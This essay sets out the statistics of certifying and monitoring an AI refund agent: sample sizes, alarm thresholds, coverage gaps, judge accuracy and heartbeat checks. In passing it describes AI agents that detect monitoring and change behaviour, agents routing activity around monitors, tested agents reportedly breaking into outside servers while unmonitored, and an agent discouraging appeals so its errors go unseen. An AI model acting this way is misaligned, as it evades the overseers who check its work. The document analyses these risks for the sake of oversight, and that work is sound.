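The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound as 3 divided by the number of clean cases. Doctors use it to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes similar reasoning in medicine and reliability engineering, where the obvious estimate of zero risk after zero failures does not help people decide how careful to be.

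All 299 cases must be free of violations. With one violation, the shop needs 473 cases in total, and with two it needs 628. Even a good agent often fails the 299-case test. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.8% has a 9% chance.

The shop also has to either fix the number of cases beforehand or use a method that lets reviewers stop at any time, which takes more cases. If reviewers may stop whenever the result looks good, the ordinary bound is too optimistic. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) covers a related problem, in which a company runs an updated model alongside the old one and counts how often its behaviour changes where it shouldn't. To certify a rate below 2%, a fixed test needs 149 clean cases, while the paper's anytime-valid version needs 451. By the same formula, a 1% limit needs 984 instead of 299. The paper attributes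 the extra cases to allowing for an unknown rate. A test designed on the assumption that there are no violations would need only the minimum, but after a single violation it could never certify the limit. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses an anytime-valid upper bound for the current period, so reviewers can decide as they go whether to read more cases.

### What the count takes for granted

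The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If 60 of the 299 come from one faulty batch of kettles, those 60 repeatedly test how the agent handles kettles, and only 239 test anything else. Test requests that reword ten basic questions have the same weakness.

The bound also holds only if reviewers drew the cases at random from all the agent's activity and recognise every violation. If phone calls are not logged, the bound covers only chats, and if reviewers miss half the violations, the true bound is about twice as high.

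The violation rate and the configured system also have to stay the same while the cases accumulate. For a limit of 0.1%, the supplier would have to keep the model unchanged for 15 months. If it replaces the model every four months, the shop collects at most about 800 cases per version.

Late labels cause another difficulty. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that if the labels still to come could be anything, no amount of past evidence can guarantee the current error rate. A company has to assume some limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Deng's method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. Suppose the shop assumes that the violation rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, and its labelled cases are two months old on average. The old cases then have to show a rate below 0.8% to support a current limit of 1%, which takes 373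 clean cases instead of 299. If the rate can rise by 0.3 points a month, the same 373 cases support a limit of only 1.4%. Nobody can determine the right allowance from the unlabelled data, so somebody has to choose it and defend the choice.

When a test uses prepared prompts, evaluators must also show that its results apply to real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for this: enough cases, inputs that resemble real use, and good results that carry over to inputs the test didn't contain. Adding more cases can help only with the first requirement.

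### When the limit is very low

Engineers worked through this arithmetic long before language models existed. Aviation authorities may want a critical failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show that at 95% confidence by testing alone, a company would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than 300 years. Butler and Finelli, of NASA, concluded in 1993 that nobody could establish the reliability of life-critical software this way. Littlewood and Strigini argued the same year that a system known only to have run for a certain time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

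Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. After any major software update along the way, it would be unclear how many of the earlier miles still counted.

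The usual reply is Bayesian. These calculations treat the test as the only evidence, but engineers know other things about a system before it starts, and this knowledge can reduce the number of cases they need. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent's true violation rate is either 0.5% or 2%. Each clean case makes the worse rate a little less likely, and 100 of them cut its odds to about a fifth of what they were. The number of clean cases needed to bring the probability of the worse rate down to 5% depends on what the shop believed at the start:

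| Initial probability of the worse rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 103 |
| 50% | 194 |
| 80% | 286 |

The reply is correct, but it makes the conclusion depend on the starting belief. If the shop's 20% comes from tests of the same model on similar requests, the shorter test is justified. If it comes from the supplier's brochure, the shop has assumed part of its conclusion. The two-rate example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it leaves out rates such as 1.1%, which breach the condition but are very hard to tell from 0.9%.

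When failures are rare, a clean test barely changes even a good starting belief about their rate. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts cut the odds of the higher one by a factor of almost 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by only 23%. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check these figures with a calculator.

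Her solution is a more revealing test. Suppose a skilled attacker would break an unsafe system in 90% of attempts and a safe one in 10%. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. At the 0.1% rate, it would take about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts to do the same. The percentages are invented, but they show why the shop should test its $500 limit by deliberately trying to break it rather than wait for a customer to try. An attack that breaks safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence of whether a system is safe, however often it succeeds.

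### How to choose the thresholds

The conventional 95% confidence level does not account for the consequences of mistakes. By setting a 1% limit on 10,000 cases a month, the shop has agreed to tolerate 100 violations, or $5,000 of harm at $50 each. If a violation could do serious damage, the shop should lower the limit or require more confidence before it accepts the agent. At 99% confidence, the shop would need 459 clean cases to support a 1% limit.

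Raising an alarm threshold reduces spending on false alarms but lets failures continue longer. Suppose an agent's violation rate is normally 0.8%, and once a year something raises it to 1.9%. The increase causes 110 extra violations a month, which cost $5,500. The last two columns show the total yearly cost of false alarms and delayed detection if each false alarm costs $4,000 or $20,000, respectively.

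| Alarm at (violations in 200) | False alarms a year | Average months to detect 1.9% | Yearly cost, cheap false alarms | Yearly cost, expensive false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | $18,000 | $59,000 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | $14,000 | $29,000 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 | $18,000 | $22,000 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 5.5 | $30,000 | $31,000 |

The shop should act at 4 violations if false alarms are cheap and at 5 if they are expensive. If each violation cost $500 instead of $50, delay would cost more, and these thresholds would drop to 3 and 4. The 95% test, which requires 6 violations, isn't the best choice in any of these cases.

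The shop can also start with a less demanding response to an alarm. It currently plans to have staff approve every refund until someone finds the cause, which takes a lot of work. If 3 violations instead led reviewers to read another 300 cases, which would take about 50 hours, the shop could react early and require staff approval only when the evidence is stronger.

This calculation works for frequent harms that can be priced. An average cost is misleading when the harm is irreversible, because a company can't make up for a death with many months of low monitoring costs. In that case, the shop should rely on a control that prevents the failure and set the alarm to sound at the first sign that the control has stopped working.

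### How a moving baseline hides slow decline

Thresholds also depend on what the shop compares the agent with. Suppose it compares each month's violation rate with the previous month's and tolerates a rise of 0.2 percentage points. If the rate rises by 0.1 points a month, it will go from 0.8% to 2.0% in a year, twice the limit, without setting off an alarm. Perfect measurements wouldn't help, because each monthly rise is within the tolerance.

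Some detectors reset their baseline automatically. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined *conformal test martingales*, which accumulate evidence against the claim that new data look like earlier data from the same stream. After a change, that evidence can fade as the changed data become the "new normal". When the researchers made the data harmful from the first case, the detectors didn't react, because every case looked like the ones before it. If a shop switched on such a monitor the day after a bad update, the bad decisions would become the monitor's baseline.

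A fixed baseline can also fail. In Solozobov's loan data, comparing inputs with those of 2008 kept the monitors in alarm for years, until the alarms were no longer informative. The shop can avoid both problems by treating inputs and violations differently. It can update its baseline for what customers usually ask, because a change there only calls for a closer look. The limit on violations should stay at 1%, and any comparison with the agent's original performance should always use the violation rate at approval.

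Small changes to the system itself can add up in the same way. After twenty small edits to the prompt, the shop may be running an agent that nobody approved. In Srivastava's scheme, a minor update to a component usually leaves existing evidence valid or calls for a quick review. He acknowledges that the scheme doesn't account for many minor updates in a row, and advises organisations to set a limit on their total.

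Sometimes the shop should reset its baseline. When it shortens its return period to 14 days, the old violation rate was measured under a different rule, so the shop should approve the agent again, record who agreed to the new baseline and why, and start counting clean cases from zero.

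## What does silence prove when part of the system is not observed?

A clean case counts in the refund agent's favour only if a reviewer would have noticed a violation in it. Similarly, a month without alarms is evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that a violation would probably have triggered one. Suppose 9,500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly cases are chats and 500 are phone calls, which nobody logs. The automated judge may flag a forbidden refund paid in a chat, but it will raise no alarm about the phone calls whether or not the agent pays forbidden refunds in them.

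### How much a quiet month proves

An *argument from ignorance* concludes that something didn't happen because there is no evidence that it did. Such arguments can be strong, despite the popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A driver who looks at an empty parking space has excellent evidence that no car is in it, because she would have seen one. A biologist who finds no fossil of an intermediate species has much weaker evidence that it never lived, because few animals leave fossils. The strength of the argument depends on how much more likely silence is when nothing happened than when something did.

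The physicist Arthur Eddington described the extreme case in 1939. A zoologist fishes with a net whose holes are two inches wide, catches nothing shorter than two inches, and concludes that the sea contains no smaller creatures. The catch would look the same if the sea were full of them, so it is no evidence either way, however large it is.

Most monitors are better than that net. With coverage c and sensitivity s, a single violation at a random point in the agent's activity has a chance c of falling where the monitor can observe it, and then a chance s of triggering a flag. The monitor therefore stays silent with probability 1 − cs. At a coverage of 60% and a sensitivity of 70%, that is 58%. If the monitor never raises false alarms, and the shop thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of one violation this week, then after a silent week the chance is

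0.20 × 0.58 / (0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80) ≈ 12.7%

So the silent week is only weak evidence that the agent behaved well. With perfect sensitivity, the chance of a violation would fall to 9.1%; with full coverage instead, it would fall to 7.0%. If violations could occur only in the unobserved 40%, the monitor would be silent whether or not one occurred, and the chance would stay at 20%.

Silence is better evidence against a widespread problem than against a single mistake. If five violations were scattered independently through the agent's work, this monitor would miss all five only about 7% of the time. But if they all came from the same fault in how the agent handles phone calls, the monitor would miss every one.

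For the same reason, many quiet months may prove little more than a few. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has a fault that causes one violation a month. The fault is equally likely to affect chats, where the monitor would catch each violation 70% of the time, or calls, where it would catch none. After one quiet month, the chance of a fault falls to 14.0%. After three it is 11.4%, and after a year it is 11.1%. By then the shop has practically ruled out a fault in the chats but has learned nothing about the calls.

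The opposite mistake is to treat silence as a sign of guilt. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, describes a 1942 hearing about Japanese-Americans, whom the US government was about to intern. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, the Californian politician Earl Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But if sabotage would have made Warren more suspicious, its absence should have made him less so, if only slightly. Similarly, if a shop would treat an alarm as evidence against the agent, it can't also treat the lack of one as evidence against the agent.

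Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that silence can count even where evidence was unlikely. Scientists who study the distant past argue from missing evidence even though they rarely expect to find any. Brewer considers this justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Similarly, if no customer appeals a refusal for a month, the shop learns little about the refusals, but it has a reason to check whether customers can find the appeal form.

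### The worst case

The calculation above needs a starting belief about the agent. *Worst-case bounds* don't. Let c be the share of cases that the shop observes, p the violation rate among them, and q the unknown rate among the rest. The overall rate is c·p + (1 − c)·q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between

c·p and c·p + (1 − c)

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing this kind of analysis in 1989, and notes that the range is exactly as wide as the share of missing outcomes. The table applies the analysis to the refund agent, assuming the shop knows the exact rate among the observed cases.

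| Cases observed | Violation rate among them | Possible overall rate | Status at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 0% to 5% | Unresolved |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% to 5.5% | Unresolved |
| 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% to 0.9% | Holds |
| 60% | 2% | 1.2% to 41.2% | Broken |

With 95% coverage, the shop can't show that the condition holds even if every observed case is clean, because all 500 unobserved phone calls might have broken the rules. If 0.8% of observed cases broke the rules, the shop would have to observe about 99.8% of all cases to show that the condition holds without assuming anything about the calls. Proving a breach is easier. If 2% of observed cases break the rules and coverage is 60%, the agent has broken the condition even if every unobserved case is clean.

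Reading more chats doesn't narrow the range below the share that is missing. After 200 clean chats, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate is 6.4%. After nearly 3,000, it is 5.1%, and it can never fall below 5%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that uncertainty from missing data is fundamentally different from the uncertainty of a small sample. A larger sample gives a more precise answer about the chats, but the shop also needs to know about the calls.

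### Why gaps are seldom random

It's hard to believe that an agent breaks the rules in every phone call, so the shop might instead assume that calls go about as well as chats. Statisticians call cases *missing at random* if, among cases with the same known facts, such as product and price, the agent is as likely to have broken the rules in the missing cases as in the observed ones. The shop can't test this assumption without the missing outcomes. Horowitz and Manski (1995) made the same point about people who don't answer surveys. Except in special cases, an exact figure for the whole population depends on untestable assumptions about those people, but a bound can be calculated without them.

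The assumption is often wrong because most gaps have a cause, and the cause may also affect the risk:

| Cause of the gap | Example at the shop | Why the missing cases may be worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The judge skips refunds under $20 | A dishonest customer can split a large claim into small ones |
| Privacy | The log leaves out chats that mention illness | These customers more often ask for exceptions to the policy |
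| New tools | The agent starts taking calls before anyone connects them to the log | Nobody has tested the agent much on calls |
| Outages | The log server fails on the busiest day of December | Staff approve large refunds in a hurry |
| Concealment | An employee handles friends' refunds by phone | The employee chose the phone because nobody logs it |

Unlogged conversations are sometimes less likely to contain failures than logged ones. If the shop logs only the difficult conversations that the agent passed to staff, the missing ones are probably easier. But a coverage figure shows only how much was logged, so someone has to check whether the missing conversations are more or less likely to contain failures.

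*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar gaps in how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own research and programming. Running the best monitor on everything is expensive, so companies often apply cheap monitors widely and reserve strong ones for activity they consider risky. Gaps arise if the rules for choosing a monitor send risky work to a weak one, if some traffic is exempt, or if records are incomplete.

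OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But in 2026, agents it was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests involved. Coverage can be nearly complete in one category of activity and absent in another. Even a small gap limits only the rate of unobserved violations. If monitoring misses 0.1% of a million actions, a thousand go unobserved, and one of those can be enough for a break-in.

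The investigators of that incident estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the isolated environments in which the agents ran had reset or shut down early. An agent that tries something unusual may be more likely to crash its environment, so the missing activity may not be representative of the rest. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes companies whose monitor covers almost all internal coding work. The small unmonitored remainder is mostly in custom-built or local setups, which is probably where people do the least standard work.

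### Assumptions between the two extremes

The shop doesn't have to choose between assuming nothing about the calls and assuming that they are like the chats. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes *bounded-variation assumptions*, which limit how far the average outcome among missing cases may differ from the average among observed ones. If the violation rate is at most d percentage points higher in calls than in chats, the overall rate is at most

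p + (1 − c)·d

With p at 0.5% and coverage at 95%, a difference of 3 points gives an upper limit of 0.65%, well within the condition.

The shop can also use the formula to work out how bad the calls would have to be to break the condition. Their violation rate would have to be 10 points worse, or above 10.5%. The agent's 6% rate on bundles would be low enough, but its 40% rate on engraved goods would not. The shop therefore has a reason to believe that the condition holds if its sales records show that callers rarely buy engraved goods, and a reason to doubt it if most calls are about them.

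Knowing why each case is missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a study in Malawi, in which people's HIV status was missing for several recorded reasons. Researchers can treat some of those reasons as random and make no assumption about the others. Suppose 300 of the shop's 500 unlogged cases disappeared when a power cut stopped the log server, and the other 200 were calls. If the 300 resemble the logged cases, the worst-case overall rate falls from about 5.5% to 2.5%. That assumption is reasonable if the power cut affected the whole street, but not if unusually long conversations overloaded the server.

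Stronger assumptions of this kind give more powerful but less credible conclusions, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. As with the acceptance threshold, the shop should fix its limit on d before it knows the result, and write down its reasons. Better data can reduce the need for strong assumptions, and the most useful data would come from the calls themselves.

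### Auditing the unobserved part

Suppose the phone system records 59 of the month's 500 calls, chosen at random, and reviewers find no violations. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate in calls is then about 4.95%. Since calls are only 5% of all cases, they add at most about 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate, instead of the 5 points possible when no calls are observed. Reviewing more chats could not lower that 5-point limit. Reviewing the 59 calls takes about ten hours, at ten minutes each.

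To make a claim about all cases, the shop has to combine this bound with one for the chats. If it uses 97.5% confidence for each bound to keep 95% overall, 59 clean calls and about 500 clean chats are enough to support the 1% limit.

Once the phone system can record calls, a single random sample of 299 cases from chats and calls together would also be enough. This would be cheaper than the separate audit, but the sample would include only about 15 calls. Even if none of those contained a violation, the violation rate among callers could still be as high as 18%. The separate audit is better if the shop also wants to know whether callers are treated fairly.

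The audit works only if the shop can listen to nearly all the calls it selected. Suppose 9 of the 59 customers refuse to be recorded. If the shop counts each refusal as a possible violation, the upper bound on the violation rate for calls rises to about 25%. Calls could then contribute about 1.25 percentage points to the overall rate, which alone exceeds the limit. Replacing the nine with willing customers would hide the problem, because people attempting fraud have a good reason to refuse.

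*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may detect monitoring and change its behaviour, just as a model may recognise a test. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools or incentives. If the phone system adds "this call is being recorded" to the text that the refund agent receives, the agent can tell which calls are recorded, and its behaviour on those calls may not show how it behaves on the others. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends collecting records through a one-way channel, so that nothing about the monitoring reaches the agent. The shop can keep the notice out of the agent's input, but it still has to tell its customers, who may make more honest claims when they know they are being recorded.

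Outsiders can find gaps that the organisation didn't know about. In March 2026, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only work done through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and missed the helper agents that other agents start. They recommend such *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators have access similar to an employee's, and want the evaluators to test whether agents can route their activity around the monitor. A three-week pilot by one person can't establish how many gaps remain.

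An audit of this kind also needs a list of everything that happened, including what nobody observed. The shop knows from its phone bill that there were 500 calls. If the agent also answers messages on a social network and nobody counts them, then c is unknown and the worst-case formula cannot be used.

### Failures that available signals can't reveal

Like the upper bound for clean cases, the worst-case formula assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they look at. If they always miss a certain kind of violation, even 100% coverage puts no limit on how common that kind is.

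Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, distinguishes two reasons why every measurement may look normal during a failure. The blindness is *incidental* if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has set up a monitor to check them. Bajaj's example is personal data leaking into a model's answers because nobody configured a simple text filter, which can be remedied by installing the filter. The blindness is *structural* if no calculation from the available signals could distinguish the failing system from a healthy one, in which case a new kind of measurement is needed.

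The refund agent can have both problems. Its log contains the date of every order and every refund, but if no program compares them, the agent can pay claims outside the return period for months without an alarm. A few lines of code to compare the dates would fix this. The empty box is a structural case, because the chat, the order and the log look the same as they would for an honest return.

The boundary between structural and incidental blindness depends on which signals count as available. If the courier already weighs every parcel and the shop could request the figures, the empty box becomes a case of incidental blindness. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is hard to classify for the same reason. A widely used library for training language models contained a wrong formula, which distorted the training while the usual charts looked healthy. A contributor found the error by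 comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the error without that comparison, but also lists an audit of the individual ratios in the formula as a way to find it, and the software could presumably have recorded those ratios. Bajaj, an independent researcher, also classifies a collection of incidents, and counts as incidental most of the deployment failures that came from changed models, faulty integration and faulty evaluation. If that is right, a monitor that somebody could have installed would have caught many of them.

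Some failures also remove the evidence that they happened. Kasneci and Kasneci describe systems that weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught their errors. Suppose the refund agent starts to end every refusal with the sentence "This decision is final". Customers stop appealing. The number of successful appeals, one of the shop's few sources of evidence about wrongful refusals, then falls to zero, which looks like an improvement on a chart.

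### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Two statistical methods use the failures that people have found to estimate how many remain hidden. Ecologists use the first, *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

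The shop can do the same with two sources of evidence. Suppose the automated judge leads reviewers to 60 confirmed violations in a month, customer appeals lead them to 30, and 12 of these appear on both lists. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 30 / 12 = 150

The two lists contain 78 different violations, so about 72 remain undiscovered, and the overall rate is about 1.5%, not 0.78%.

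This estimate assumes that the sources are independent and that each is as likely to find one violation as another. If both tend to find the obvious cases, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. If the judge mostly finds wrongful payments and appeals reveal only wrongful refusals, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. Violations that neither source could find don't affect the estimate, so it would still be 150 if the agent made another 100 mistakes on the phone.

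The other method, *Good-Turing estimation*, comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose the 24 or so violations that the shop's reviewers find in a year fall into nine kinds, such as "wrong amount on a bundle" or "refund after the return period", and six of those kinds occurred only once. The chance that the next violation will be of a new kind is then about 6/24, or 25%.

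That is a reason not to rely only on a list of known failures. If the shop writes an automatic check for each of the nine kinds, it should expect about a quarter of future violations to escape all of them. But with only 24 violations the estimate is rough, and it changes if reviewers define the kinds more finely. It doesn't measure how harmful the new kinds would be, and it assumes that the next violation comes from the same agent and the same mix of requests. It also covers only violations that the reviewers can recognise. If every kind has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though a rare and expensive new kind could still occur.

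Both methods can therefore show that there are more failures than the known ones, which is a good reason to look further. They can't show that no other failures remain, because they rely on what the existing sources can detect.

### Would this standard condemn every system?

No organisation observes everything. Complete recording would be expensive and would often violate customers' privacy, and even a perfect record of the chats wouldn't show what was in the returned boxes. One objection is that if every gap counted against a system, nobody could ever approve one. Statisticians have had a similar complaint about worst-case bounds. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran considered these bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative.

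*The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that even 99% coverage is inadequate for AI agents, because the gap compounds over the hundreds or thousands of actions in a task. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being observed, a task with 100 actions has a 63% chance of containing at least one unobserved action. But the unobserved share is still 1%, so a violation at a random point has a 99% chance of being observed. Compounding matters when a single unobserved action could do great damage, or when someone can time a violation for an unobserved moment.

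*The Two Boundaries* favors mechanisms that block harmful actions over monitors that only observe them. Such a control can limit harm even in unobserved activity. The shop's payment server holds every refund above $100 for approval, whether the request came by chat or by phone. If the server also allows only one payment per call, 500 unobserved calls a month can cost the shop at most $50,000 in refunds that no person approved. The shop can rely on that limit without monitoring the calls, as long as it has tested the server. But the server can't reveal or prevent wrongful refusals, so the condition remains unresolved.

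Complete observation is an impossible requirement, as the objection says, but a gap only narrows what the organisation may claim. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* shows that incomplete data can still support a finding, such as a range of possible values. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, limits every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence. After 299 clean chats, for example, the shop may claim that the agent meets the 1% limit in chats, but not in all requests. If a customer or regulator needs the wider claim, the shop has to audit the calls or defend an assumption about them.

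The value of a narrow claim depends on the possible harm. A shop that can lose at most $100 on an unobserved call may accept an unresolved 5%. For tests of capable agents, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires activity to stop once nobody can monitor it adequately, which makes sense if a single unobserved action could affect people outside the test.

A gap doesn't show misconduct either, unless misconduct would have made that gap more likely. Suppose the software company that runs the shop's log deletes all records after 30 days. It would do this whether or not the agent was breaking the rules, so the deletion isn't evidence of guilt, though it may destroy evidence that would have settled a dispute. Suppose instead that someone deletes the log of one case the day after a customer complains about it. If honest staff would lose such a log 2% of the time, and staff with something to hide would delete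 it 40% of the time, its disappearance multiplies the odds of concealment by 20.

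## How can anyone tell that the monitor itself has stopped working?

A monitor's sensitivity can drop to zero overnight. The shop may not notice, because a broken monitor and a well-behaved agent both produce a month without alarms. The shop therefore has to test the monitor as well as the agent.

### How a monitor fails quietly

Suppose the program that copies finished cases from the chat server to the automated judge crashes on a Friday evening. The judge receives no cases, so it flags none, and the chart of violations drops to zero. A partial failure is harder to spot. If the program fails to copy conversations of more than thirty messages, the judge still receives most cases, but not the long arguments in which the agent may be most likely to give in.

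A changed data format can have the same effect. Suppose an automatic check compares each refund with the order's price, and an update to the payment tool renames the field "amount" to "amount_cents". The check finds nothing under the old name, treats the refund as zero, and passes every case.

A supplier may replace the judge's model without notice, just as it may replace the agent's. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, point out that a control can keep returning findings after such a swap. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge of the same answers. Average scores rose on eight of nine quality measures, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a company that saw only the scores would have thought its product had improved.

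Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate because the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift*. For example, a judge whose instructions cover kettles and coats may be wrong about whether a sofa is damaged.

A monitor can detect a problem without alerting anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A built-in judge scored each conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail gate was supposed to stop bad ones. The gate passed all 100 conversations in a simulated set, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. It also passed all 220 conversations in a larger set, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The judge also had no category for mistakes with the cart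 or the order confirmation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under "brand voice".

The three researchers work for a company, Lumivate. Their simulation deliberately included many difficult conversations, so the share of missed defects may be lower with real customers. But the missing connection between the judge and the gate doesn't depend on the mix of conversations. A better judge would not have helped, because the gate did not use anything the judge wrote.

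### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Even a working judge flags some acceptable cases and misses some violations. If the shop knows how often it makes each mistake, it can estimate the true violation rate from the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. If a judge with a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 60% flags 2% of cases, the true violation rate is 0.01/0.59, or about 1.7%. In 10,000 cases, there are about 170 violations. The judge flags 102 of them and wrongly flags 98 acceptable cases, for a total of 200.

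Now suppose an update halves the judge's sensitivity to 30% while the agent stays the same. The judge flags only 51 of the 170 violations, plus the same 98 acceptable cases, so the flagged rate falls to about 1.5% and the agent appears to have improved. If the shop still uses the old sensitivity to correct this rate, the correction makes the mistake worse, because the estimated violation rate falls from 1.7% to 0.8%, which is below the 1% limit.

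When violations are rare, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on specificity. With a sensitivity of 60% and 2% of cases flagged, a specificity of 99.5% implies a true rate of 2.5%, while a specificity of 98% implies a rate of zero. Reviewers would have to label roughly 1,500 acceptable cases to measure a specificity of about 99% to within half a percentage point.

Published corrections often rest on far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, and corrected the result with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. Three false flags among 94 cases are compatible with a false-flag rate from under 1% to about 9%. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty, and its question doesn't require great precision. The shop needs a more precise estimate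 because its limit is only 1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 80%, the denominator is 0.1, so a 1-percentage-point error in the flagged rate becomes a 10-point error in the estimate.

The correction also needs error rates measured on cases like the ones being monitored. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that a labelling model may do worse on some kinds of content than others, so error rates from a conveniently chosen test set can make the corrected figure wrong too. The shop shouldn't apply error rates measured for its judge on ordinary refunds to a month full of bundles.

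If the judge flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei's gate flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the 23 defects, and only human review revealed them.

### How accurate are automated judges?

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source system that uses small language models as judges to check another model's answers for compliance while that model is in use. Each judge scores answers against a criterion such as data privacy or transparency. When the judges disagree strongly, GOVLLM sends the decision to a person. When a model's score falls below a set level, GOVLLM suspends the model until someone has investigated.

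To test the judges, Dussert prepared 49 examples, each with four yes-or-no questions and the expected answers. The four judges, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, gave the expected answer between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, averaged over three question orders. Random guessing would score about 50%. Changing only the order of the questions lowered one judge's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

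A consistent judge wasn't necessarily accurate. The judge that scored 51.5% got that score in every question order, and its stated reasons supported its scores 92.7% of the time. A judge that passes every answer would be "perfectly reliable and entirely invalid", in Dussert's words. The shop therefore can't validate its judge by checking whether two runs give the same verdicts.

Dussert got a better result, 72.6%, by assigning each criterion to the judge that did best on it. But Dussert used the same 49 examples to choose the judges and to score the panel, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases. With at most ten examples per criterion, Dussert estimates a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points for each, and outside experts have not yet validated the expected answers. Nobody has tested GOVLLM's drift detection on production data. The experiment shows that small judges can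 be unreliable, but we can't use it to predict how well a larger model would judge refunds.

### Heartbeats

A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. A second program raises an alarm when the signal doesn't arrive. This lets the shop tell "nothing happened" from "nothing was recorded". The second program should run on a different machine, or one power cut will stop both.

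The shop can check the monitor with a test case whose answer is known. Each hour, it can send an obviously forbidden refund from a test account through the chat server, the log and the judge, and expect a flag within ten minutes. If no flag appears, some part of this path has failed. A simple heartbeat shows only that the program is running, because the judge could send one every minute while it waits for cases that never arrive.

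The shop should also compare the number of cases with the number of verdicts. If the chat server handled 330 cases on Tuesday and the judge returned 214 verdicts, 116 cases were not judged. The daily report should therefore say "no violations in the 214 cases judged, out of 330", and charts should show missing data as a gap, not a zero.

Even the judge's false flags help show that it is still working. At 330 cases a day and a 2% flag rate, the shop expects six or seven flags a day. A day with none would happen by chance only about once in 800 days, so someone should check the judge that same evening.

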